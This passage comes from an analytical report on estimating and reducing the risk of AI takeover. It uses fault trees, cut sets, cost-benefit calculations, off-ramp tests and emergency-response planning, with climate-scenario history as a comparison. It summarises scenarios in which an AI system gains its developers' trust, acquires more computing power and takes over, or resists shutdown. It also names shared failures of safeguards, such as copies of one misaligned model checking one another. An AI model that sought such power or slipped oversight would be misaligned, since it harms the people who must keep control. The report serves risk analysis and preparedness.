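They compare these stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where a danger gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The chance of doom is therefore the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of saving humanity after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of doom is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

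Cappelen and colleagues think this approach requires optimists to explain how people will survive, instead of just calling stories of destruction speculative. A worldwide ban, for instance, would have to hold for thousands of years even though each country could gain by breaking it. They conclude that optimists would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk.

However, four safeguards can together make doom unlikely even if none of them is very reliable. If each worked 70% of the time after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of doom would be less than 1%. The pessimist has to argue that the later safeguards would work much less often than that. This is plausible, since a world too competitive to agree on a ban might also neglect oversight, but the list of stories doesn't establish that the failures are linked in this way.

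In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) argues that the method gives an upper bound on the probability of doom because it may overlook ways to survive. Chains of premises like Carlsmith's may overlook ways catastrophe could happen and so give a lower bound, which is why Dung recommends using both. The bounds are useful only if the estimates for the listed routes are sound.

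Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which aligned systems restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues agree to add it as a fifth story. They accept that their method gives an upper bound on the danger, but doubt that it overstates the danger by much. They compare it to listing the usual reasons a friend might miss a party, since the friend's actual reason is seldom missing from the list. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have been to many parties but have never lived alongside superintelligence.

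Humanity could also survive, in their sense, some kinds of takeover. They don't count it as doom if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. This would still be a takeover if people could never regain that power, so takeover could be more likely than doom.

Soares says that survival needs everything on his long list, while Cappelen and colleagues say that one story is enough. These claims are compatible if most of his requirements belong inside the alignment story. Survival then needs any one of a technical plateau, a ban, oversight, or a successful alignment effort, and the alignment effort needs many things to go right. Soares's 2022 list omits the international ban that he and Yudkowsky later proposed. Adding a ban would provide another way to survive, but would not make the alignment effort easier.

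### A tree with two routes

The two descriptions of the problem always give the same answer if they are based on the same facts. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that takeover requires a misaligned AI system in wide use (0.4) AND success by either a sudden route (0.2) OR a gradual route (0.3), where the route probabilities assume such a system is already in use.

If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.44. The chance of takeover is then 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176.

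The same tree also gives the probability that people keep control. This happens if no misaligned system comes into wide use (0.6), or if one does and both routes fail (0.4 × 0.56 = 0.224). The total is 0.824, or 1 − 0.176. An optimist can correctly say that takeover needs two things to go wrong, and a pessimist can correctly reply that people must block both routes once a misaligned system is in wide use, but the odds are the same under either description.

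The two routes probably aren't independent, though. Weak institutions, like those on Kasirzadeh's path of accumulating harms, could make both easier. But the overlap could be small if the routes require different conditions, for example if sudden takeover requires one dominant system and gradual takeover requires many competing ones.

The table keeps the routes at 0.2 and 0.3 and changes only how often both would succeed in the same world.

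| How the routes are related | Chance that both would succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never succeed in the same world | 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| They are independent | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.176 |
| They often succeed in the same worlds | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.152 |
| The sudden route works only where the gradual one would too | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.120 |

Positive correlation between the routes lowers the chance of takeover here because the routes more often lead to takeover in the same worlds, so fewer worlds have a takeover at all. In the last row, the sudden route adds nothing to the total chance. Blocking it would change how takeover happened, and perhaps how soon, but not whether it happened.

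Correlation across an AND gate has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careless and half are careful, and that carelessness makes every step easier:

- In a careless world, a misaligned system comes into wide use with a chance of 0.6, and the routes then succeed with chances of 0.3 and 0.45.
- In a careful world, the corresponding figures are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15.

The averages across the two kinds of world are still 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. But the chance of takeover is about 0.369 in a careless world and 0.047 in a careful one, even if the routes are independent within each. The overall chance is 0.208. Someone who estimated each step separately and multiplied the averages would get only 0.176, because they would miss that misaligned systems come into use mostly in the worlds that are worst at stopping them.

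Several safeguards can fail together for the same reason, which engineers call a common cause. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all of the backup generators. Treating each generator's failure as independent would have made such an accident look almost impossible. AI safeguards could also share a weakness if, for example, a company used copies of one misaligned model to check one another's work.

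One action can also affect several routes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that a measure which reduces one danger may increase another. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies could keep them from dangerous users, but it could also concentrate power. In the example with independent routes, suppose a restriction lowers the chance of the sudden route from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises the chance of the gradual route from 0.3 to 0.4, because fewer people can question how the systems are used. The chance of takeover rises slightly, from 0.176 to 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.184.

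## Finding intervention points and off-ramps

A fault tree shows which events would have to combine to produce a takeover. To prevent one, people also need to know who could stop each event and how much time they would have to do it.

Barrett and Baum attach decisions to their fault tree, with arrows to the events that each decision could affect. For example, governments could set up review boards with the power to reject risky AI research. But a board in one country might have no authority over research in another, and it could miss a secret project. People could also try to enhance human abilities enough to keep up with AI, but the technology to do so might arrive after the dangerous AI does. An action that looks good on the diagram can therefore fail because the people involved lack authority, information or time.

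### Six questions for each step

An analyst can look for these problems by asking the same six questions about every step in a chain:

1. What would block this step?
2. Who can block it?
3. What would they observe first?
4. How long would it take them to act?
5. When does the window for acting close?
6. If they succeed, could the process reach the same outcome by another route?

Even an important step is an intervention point only if someone can block it in time. If another route is open, blocking the step may only change how the takeover happens.

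*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which intervention becomes harder over time. An AI company's previous system made its research two to three times as fast, and its new one makes research about ten times as fast. Under competitive pressure, the company hands much of its research over to the new system. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they think a less cautious developer would catch up. Within a few days to a few months, the system becomes far more intelligent than the best human scientists. It wins the leaders' trust with a series of discoveries, persuades them to give it more computing power, and eventually takes over.

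The table applies the six questions to two steps in this story.

| Question | The company automates its research | The system gains resources and influence |
|---|---|---|
| What would block it? | Halting the work and securing the model | Refusing to give it more computing power or wider use |
| Who can block it? | The company's leaders or the government | The same people, but the leaders now trust the system |
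| What would they observe first? | Worrying test results and much faster research | Impressive discoveries, which look like success |
| How long would it take? | About 48 hours for the first steps | Probably longer, since few researchers still understand the work |
| When does the window close? | Days to months after automation begins | When the system can overpower people |
| Is there another route? | A rival builds a similar system, or a foreign state steals this one | The same routes remain open |

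Wasil and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the best time to intervene is before AI research begins to accelerate itself. Such acceleration was mostly a prediction then. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, probably due mainly to AI-assisted research, suggests that the early part of this period may already be ending. But the speed-up is still far below the scenario's tenfold increase, and people at the company can still understand and redirect the work.

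### Cut sets and importance

Engineers have two standard ways to compare the steps in a fault tree. A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to produce the unwanted outcome. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave a combination that is no longer enough.

In the tree from the previous section, takeover requires a misaligned system in wide use (0.4) and success by either a sudden route (0.2) or a gradual route (0.3). The tree has two minimal cut sets:

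- misaligned use and the sudden route
- misaligned use and the gradual route

To prevent takeover, people have to break both sets, either by preventing misaligned use, which belongs to both, or by blocking both routes. Blocking only the sudden route leaves the other set intact.

Critch and Tsimerman make a similar point about human extinction. They sort the ways AI could lead to it into five categories: unintended killing, and killing intended by states, by institutions, by individuals or by AI systems. Every possible case falls into at least one category, so survival requires preventing all five. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the total risk would be about 23%, and eliminating one category would only reduce it to about 19%.

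Cut sets don't take account of how likely each failure is. Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, does. It measures how much the total probability changes with the probability of one step. To calculate it, we find the chance of takeover if the step is certain and subtract the chance if the step is impossible:

- For misaligned use, this is 0.44 − 0 = 0.44.
- For the sudden route, it is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.28.
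- For the gradual route, it is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.32.

Multiplying a step's importance by the change in its probability gives the change in the total. For instance, halving the chance of misaligned use lowers the total by 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088.

| Step | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Chance of takeover after halving this step (originally 0.176) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned use | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.088 |
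| Sudden route | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.148 |
| Gradual route | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.128 |

A step's importance depends on the probabilities of the other steps, so it changes as people reduce them. If they eliminated the gradual route, the importance of the sudden route would rise from 0.28 to 0.4. Reductions in the two routes also combine. Halving the probability of each would lower the total to 0.094, almost as low as halving the probability of misaligned use would.

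These figures hold only if blocking one route leaves the other unchanged, but measures such as restricting access to advanced models may affect both.

### How feasibility, timing and cost change the ranking

Birnbaum importance tells us how much it would help to make a step less likely, but people may have no practical way to do that. Suppose a government is considering three measures, each of which would halve the probability of one step if it worked:

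- a treaty that keeps companies from widely deploying systems whose alignment they can't demonstrate
- equipment and procedures for isolating data centres in an emergency, which would make sudden takeover harder
- manual backups for essential services, which would make gradual takeover harder

The expected benefit of each intervention is its full effect multiplied by both the chance that governments adopt it and the chance that it then takes effect in time. The chances and costs below are invented.

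| Measure | Full effect (percentage points) | Chance of adoption | Chance of being in time | Expected effect (percentage points) | Cost | Expected effect per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 8.8 | 10% | 50% | 0.44 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Emergency isolation | 2.8 | 60% | 80% | 1.34 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Manual backups | 4.8 | 30% | 70% | 1.01 | 2 | 0.50 |

The treaty has the largest full effect but the smallest expected effect. Emergency isolation has the largest expected effect, but manual backups have a larger expected effect per dollar.

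The government could still pursue all three measures, including the treaty, and it may be able to raise the 10% chance of adoption. If that chance rose to 31%, the treaty would again have the largest expected effect.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) shows how judgments about feasibility can affect such a ranking. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and stricter measures, including mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards, as the least. They also became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures as the study went on.

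The experts considered whether measures were feasible as well as desirable, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, so the results don't show that mandatory standards would do less than voluntary ones if a government adopted and enforced them. But feasibility can change quickly. Less than 18 months after the study, the American government used existing export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos. That was far from a comprehensive safety law, so the experts' prediction may still prove right, but it was much more forceful than a voluntary standard. Planners who set a strong measure aside as infeasible should keep a version ready in case a crisis changes what governments are willing to do.

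### Pathways and barriers

Importance measures need a probability for every step, but many steps have no good estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) instead examines what evidence each step would need and which barriers could stop it.

Takeover scenarios describe a path on which an AI system, or people using one, begins a process that does serious harm in the real world. The process spreads widely and escapes attempts to stop it. It then causes a civilisation-wide catastrophe, and people fail to preserve or recover what they need. Evidence for one step on this path does not establish the next. For example, if an experiment showed that an AI system deceives its operators, we would still need evidence that the deception could do serious damage outside the company and that the operators couldn't stop it. Research on infrastructure shows how a failure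 in one network can spread to others, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to rebuild afterwards.

Barriers also need specific evidence. The barriers Sienicki and Sienicki consider are technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. A barrier helps only if it lies on the path in question. Better alignment might not stop a criminal from misusing an obedient system, and an evaluation that correctly identifies a danger achieves little if managers ignore the result.

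Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against simply counting barriers, since several may share a cause of failure, as Fukushima's generators did. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But if half of each check's failures come from a single shared fault, about 5% do, 50 times as many. A fourth check with the same fault would hardly help. In terms of cut sets, the shared fault is enough by itself to let a dangerous action through, whereas it would otherwise take three separate failures.

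Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery as a separate stage because even a terrible catastrophe might not be permanent. They consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. The last of these corresponds most closely to takeover. If C is a catastrophe, E is any of the permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them after a catastrophe, then

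P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers paths such as gradual disempowerment, where people may lose control without any catastrophe. If P(C) is 10%, Q is 80% and the last term is 3%, the total is 10% × (1 − 80%) + 3% = 5%. Better disaster recovery could eliminate at most the 2% from the first term.

Q, the share of catastrophes followed by recovery, can be misleading on its own. If ten of 100 possible worlds suffer a catastrophe and eight of those ten recover, Q is 80%. Suppose a new safeguard then prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Two of the three worlds that still suffer a catastrophe recover, so Q falls to 67%, even though the number of permanent losses has halved.

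On gradual paths, people have to protect their ability to recover while everything still seems to be working. They might keep training staff to do a job without AI, or preserve a legal right to reverse decisions about where to use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats partial losses of control as a normal part of any complex system, and argues that people can recover from one caused by AI only if they have systems that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

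Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how well any barrier works, so a government can't use their analysis to decide which one to fund. But they identify what researchers could measure, such as how often operators detect a particular dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, and how often they then stop it.

### Why the point of no return can precede visible harm

The last moment for an effective response may come long before anyone gets hurt. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance in December 2027, and the killing begins in 2030. This gap can exist even without a hidden plot, because people need time to respond.

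Suppose that by month 24, AI systems will run too much of a country for people to overrule them, and that the first obvious harm will occur in month 30. The only available remedy is to move essential services to independent systems. Officials would need 19 months in total: three to confirm a warning, four to agree on a response and 12 to carry it out. To finish by month 24, they need the warning by month five. If it arrives in month eight, they have already passed the point of no return, although the first obvious harm is still 22 months away.

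The deadline depends on what people have prepared. If officials had agreed on the response in advance and needed only a week to authorise it, the deadline would move from month five to late in month eight, and the same warning would arrive about three weeks before it. Detecting the danger earlier or slowing the spread of AI through essential services would also help.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier condition, a "state of vulnerability". Society reaches it when AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not completely remove the danger. Society can enter this state without any harm occurring and without people noticing.

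People can still intervene once society is in a state of vulnerability. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs, limiting what it can affect, monitoring it closely, and preparing emergency plans. They think these precautions could prevent a loss of control, but only if they kept working for as long as the vulnerability lasted. They consider it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. That conclusion comes from a theoretical model in which capabilities keep improving and economic pressure keeps pushing AI into more important roles, so it is weaker if governments can restrict those roles.

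The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* predicts that loss of control will happen "gradually, and then suddenly", which is how Ernest Hemingway described going bankrupt. If so, the best opportunities to intervene will come during the gradual phase, when there will be little visible damage to persuade people to act.

Safeguards can also fall behind during this phase, which Sienicki and Sienicki call "control lag". If a company upgrades a system every two months but takes five months to test each upgrade and adapt its safeguards, its protections will always be designed for an older system. The company can avoid this by delaying each upgrade until the safeguards are ready, but it must accept the delay before it has seen any harm.

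### Preparing for a loss of control

Since 2025, several research groups have examined what people could do after a system begins to escape control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers decide in advance how to escalate a warning, practise doing so, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly.

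Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Emergency plans can help only with the first kind. People have to prevent the second kind beforehand, or make recovery possible by strengthening the systems that a hostile AI would need to control. For example, engineers could ensure that people can always physically shut down energy infrastructure. This would postpone the point of no return without requiring anyone to outthink a superintelligence.

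Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. When automated systems interact too quickly for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. When an AI system is resisting control, officials should escalate step by step, from isolating particular systems to restricting networks and, in the most extreme case, shutting down power and industry. They should keep each restriction in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

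Circuit breakers save time because they can act before anyone understands the problem, but they also produce false alarms. One with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would trip needlessly about once every eight years. A company could tolerate that in a single data centre, but a government could not accept it for a national power grid. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic systems are generally a poor way to trigger the most drastic shutdowns.

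He counts gradual disempowerment as a kind of accident, but circuit breakers seem poorly suited to it. A market crash causes a sudden change that can trip a breaker, and the exchange can reopen afterwards. A slow loss of control may never trip one. Even if it did, people who had forgotten how to run a service without AI could not go back to doing so.

Governments have begun to recognise the problem, but their preparations are uneven. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term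 Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but no American federal plan covers what should happen after a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

International bodies could save time by adapting arrangements they already have. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis coordination procedures to cover financial shocks involving AI. Governments could then use these procedures in an emergency without first having to reach a consensus on a new treaty.

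### Testing whether an off-ramp is real

A scenario may include a moment when a company could stop or a government could step in. This is an off-ramp only if the people who would have to take it know about the danger, have the authority and practical means to act, and have a reason to do so. The table applies these tests to the company in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

| Who | Do they know about the danger? | Can they stop the work? | Do they have a reason to? |
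|---|---|---|---|
| Worried employees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company leaders | They have heard the warnings | Yes | Not enough, because they expect a competitor to continue |
| Federal officials | Not unless somebody tells them | Perhaps, with emergency powers | Some, but they consider other threats more urgent |

Nobody passes all three tests, so the company has no working off-ramp even though stopping is technically easy. The worried employees could alert the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

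Wasil and colleagues propose several ways to get this information to officials. The government could interview employees at the leading companies regularly, perhaps every month, and run a hotline with staff who understand AI emergencies. It could also place inspectors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. These measures would cost far less than developing the AI.

They would not solve the problem of incentives. The developer in the earlier numerical example keeps building at almost any level of risk if a rival is certain to build. More information about the danger won't change that decision unless it also changes what the rival does. A rule for every leading company could help by removing the fear of falling behind. An agreement like Plan A's could do the same between countries if each side could check the other's compliance.

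People must also be able to survive a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that legal authority to switch off a system is of little use to an organisation that can't run essential services without that system. Shutdown would become a usable off-ramp if the organisation had working backup equipment and staff who knew how to use it.

Finally, an off-ramp has to lead away from takeover. If one company pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead, the world may still be on a path to takeover. The pause might be worthwhile anyway if it gives governments time to act, but then it is an intervention point, and whether it leads to an off-ramp depends on what governments do next.

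### Acting early or late

Early interventions often impose little burden, but people have to make them before they know whether the danger is real. By the time the evidence is clear, the remaining options may be extremely burdensome or may not work. Wasil and colleagues describe this problem in a scenario about stolen AI models, where a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but detecting it then is less useful.

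A rough calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Suppose a takeover would do 1,000 units of harm, and let p be the chance that the world is on a path towards one.

- An early measure costs 1 unit whether or not the danger is real, and prevents 60% of takeovers. The expected loss is 1 + 400p.
- A late measure costs 50 units, but only if the danger becomes clear, and prevents 10% of takeovers. The expected loss is p × (50 + 900), or 950p.

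The early measure is better if p is above about 0.2%. If the measure cost 30 units instead of 1, p would have to be above about 5.5%. Weak evidence can therefore justify hotlines, drills and backup systems, but a long halt to AI research would need a stronger case.

The result also depends on how well late action works. If the late measure prevented 70% of takeovers, the expected loss from waiting would be 350p, and waiting would be better at any value of p. Two people could agree on the probability of takeover and still disagree about when to act if only one of them trusts governments to respond effectively in an emergency.

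The evidence on late measures is discouraging. Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's robot insurgency exercise wanted to shut down infected machines but didn't know whether the government could. Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, examined three last resorts against a rogue AI: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI systems to fight it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none of them reliable. We can't derive a success rate from exercises and analysis of hypothetical cases, but these findings make 70% look very optimistic for a system that has already spread widely.

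Early measures also have problems. The 60% figure in the calculation is as uncertain as p, since nobody can test a measure against a danger that doesn't exist yet. Repeated warnings about minor incidents could also make people less willing to heed a warning about a serious one, which is partly why Stix and colleagues want a clearer definition of loss of control.

Some preparations partly avoid this dilemma by making late action less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. Suppose a takeover would do 1,000 units of harm, and a shutdown would certainly prevent it but do 100 units of harm itself. A leader should then order the shutdown only if the chance of takeover is above 10%. If backup supplies reduced the shutdown's harm to 20 units, the threshold would fall to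 2%, so the leader could act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner.

Gruetzemacher considers such preparations more politically realistic than a pause in AI development. Companies may resist paying for equipment they hope never to use, but a country can begin without waiting for its rivals to agree, and the backups would also be useful in a cyberattack or a severe storm.

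## Whether and how to attach probabilities to paths

Whether an early measure is worth taking depends partly on the chance that the world is on a path to takeover, but many scenarios don't estimate that chance. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios. In its view, people facing deep uncertainty don't know the range of possible outcomes, and calculating probabilities can't fix that.

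It is also hard in practice to assign probabilities to the office's five scenarios because they overlap. Probabilities for a set of futures should add up to 100%, which requires that exactly one of them happens, but the office expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios or to start as one and turn into another. For example, AI progress could slow in 2028, as in Slow Burn, and take off a year later.

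The usual reply is that readers will supply their own probabilities if the authors don't, and may do it badly, for instance by treating all five scenarios as equally likely. The office also hints at what it expects, so readers could infer a ranking it never meant to publish. For example, it thinks a few large companies will probably keep their hold on the most advanced AI, which seems to count against Open Frontier, the scenario where freely available models nearly catch up.

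### The climate debate of 2001

Climate researchers had this argument about probabilities 25 years earlier. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. It then used them to project between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming over the following century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C, so people wanted to know how likely 5.8°C was.

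Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Some scenarios deserved less weight than others, and the IPCC's later account of the dispute (2007) gives the example of those that combine rapid growth in income per person with rapid population growth. Other researchers supplied their own numbers. One team estimated a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C and another, using different methods, got 1.7 to 4.9°C, both with upper ends well below 5.8°C.

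Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Grübler and others later added that nobody could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends in the late 21st century, and that no method for estimating them was accepted widely enough to pass the IPCC's review.

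The history of the highest-emission scenarios gives some support to both sides. The best known, RCP8.5, came from a later set and is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Many people came to treat it as the path the world was on. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two senior scientists who in 2021 still defended calling it a "business-as-usual" pathway.

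In April 2026, a team led by Detlef Van Vuuren published the scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment and left out emissions that high. The team judged that such levels "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*).

This is roughly the confusion that Schneider feared. But if the team's explanation is right, the world left the high path partly because of people's choices, and a forecaster writing in 2011 would have had to predict them. Pielke rejects that explanation. If he is right that cheap renewables and climate policy made no difference, the scenario may never have been plausible, and a published probability might have exposed the problem years earlier.

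The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, even though the scenario was dropped, because the climate's response is uncertain. Some researchers want to assign probabilities to scenarios, not just sort them into plausible and implausible, as the title of the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) suggests.

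### Why detailed stories mislead

Readers who supply their own probabilities tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

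It is an error to judge an invasion of Poland and a break in relations together as more likely than the break alone, because every future with both events also includes the break. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the result in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail can make a story more convincing but never more likely. Here, the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which would otherwise have seemed unexplained.

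A related habit is the simulation heuristic, in which people judge an event to be likely because they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project warns that scenario writers can do this too. After working out one future in detail, they may find it easier to picture than futures nobody has written down, and so overestimate its probability.

Multiplying the probabilities of a takeover story's steps corrects the error of judging the whole story likely because each step is. If a story has 20 steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 80% per step, it is about 1%.

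The 12% is only the chance of takeover by this exact route. In the other 88% of cases, events depart from the story at some point. If half of those cases also end in takeover, the total chance is 12% + 0.88 × 50%, or about 56%. If only 5% of them do, it is about 16%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* therefore shows only that the story probably won't come true as written, which its authors already accept. Even that product can be too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

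Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued similarly in the climate debate that any exact scenario has almost no chance of coming true, but that a scenario can represent a cluster of similar ones. People can sensibly judge one cluster more likely than another. For *AI 2027*, the cluster might be every future in which a company keeps using a system it suspects of scheming, including those where the committee votes 7–3, where there is no committee, or where the company is Chinese.

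### Three kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster who says "20%" may be unsure about three things. Suppose a scenario has two branches, in which America and China either agree to slow AI development or keep racing. The forecaster doesn't know which branch will occur, and may not know how likely an agreement is. The scenario may also have the wrong branches, since the two countries could sign an agreement and both secretly break it, or AI progress could stall and end the race without an agreement.

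To see how much each matters, suppose the chance of takeover is 5% with an agreement and 30% without one. If q is the chance of an agreement, the total is

q × 5% + (1 − q) × 30%.

| What people don't know | Assumption | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Which branch will occur | q is 40% | 20% |
| Also how likely each branch is | q is somewhere from 20% to 60% | 15–25% |
| Also whether these are the right branches | There is a 10% chance of something else, with an unknown risk of takeover | 13.5–32.5% |

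The last row comes from multiplying the 15–25% range by 0.9, then adding between 0 and 10 percentage points for the futures the model leaves out. A 10% chance of missing a branch makes the range almost twice as wide.

Researchers can narrow the range for q by studying, for example, how earlier arms treaties came about. Finding missing branches is harder. The IPCC suggests more confidence in a model's structure when models built with different methods give similar results, and when those results depend more on direct observation. Takeover scenarios mostly fall short of this standard. Several share authors or assumptions, including *AI 2027* and the exercises based on it.

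A range also doesn't show which of its values are more likely. Forecasters who have a view on that can give a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value. In the example above, if q is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 60%, the average chance of takeover is 20%, the same as if q were exactly 40%.

Averaging annual probabilities before compounding them can give the wrong answer. Suppose the annual chance of takeover is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. The average is 1% a year, which compounds to about 39% over 50 years. But the low value compounds to about 5% and the high one to about 62%, so the correct answer is their average, about 33%. The single figure also hides a useful fact, that finding out how hard alignment is would move the forecast to about 5% or 62%.

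### Choosing policies without agreed probabilities

Three years later, Nakićenović returned to the argument with Lempert and other colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They accept that probabilities are often useful, but object to making an expert consensus on them the starting point for policy. Under deep uncertainty, people may disagree about the model, the probabilities that go into it, or the values they use to rank the results. An official consensus could then lead governments to prepare too narrowly. Politicians would also tend to believe whichever experts' numbers suited the policies they already favoured.

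Lempert and colleagues propose starting with the policy. An analyst uses a computer to generate thousands of possible futures with different assumptions, and sorts them into those where the policy works well and those where it works badly. The analyst then looks for cheap protection against the bad ones. Any danger that remains does need a probability, so the analyst asks how likely it would have to be before another policy became the better choice. In one climate study they describe, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chance of severe damage and the chance of a highly variable climate.

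In the previous section's invented example, a cheap early measure was worthwhile if the chance of being on a path to takeover was above about 0.2%, and an expensive one if it was above about 5.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% should both support the cheap measure, even without agreeing on the probability. They would disagree about the expensive one, so better forecasts would be worth obtaining for that decision.

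This approach still relies on subjective judgment, because analysts choose which models and policies to compare and may leave out the future in which their favourite policy fails. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the older approach is probably more useful where scientists can define the problem well or where there are few ways to hedge.

Avoiding numbers also has a drawback, because verbal probabilities are hard to combine. If a report calls each of three steps "likely" and means 70%, the chance that all three happen could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how the steps are related. So a reader can't tell whether the whole path is likely.

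### Conditional trees

A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project from May 2022 to October 2023 to find the events that would be most informative about AI risk.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named plausible events that would change their estimate a good deal. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though sometimes only if an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

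Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, which included two existing questions from a forecasting website. They asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six of the 13.

The researchers ranked the questions by how much a person could expect the answer to change their forecast. A question about an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen ranks low. A person's forecasts also have to be consistent. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10%, gives a warning event a 20% chance, and would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, they have to lower their estimate to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Someone who starts at 1% can't consistently say that an event with a 50% chance would raise their estimate to 5%, because that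 outcome alone contributes 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%. The researchers checked for such answers and asked people to revise them.

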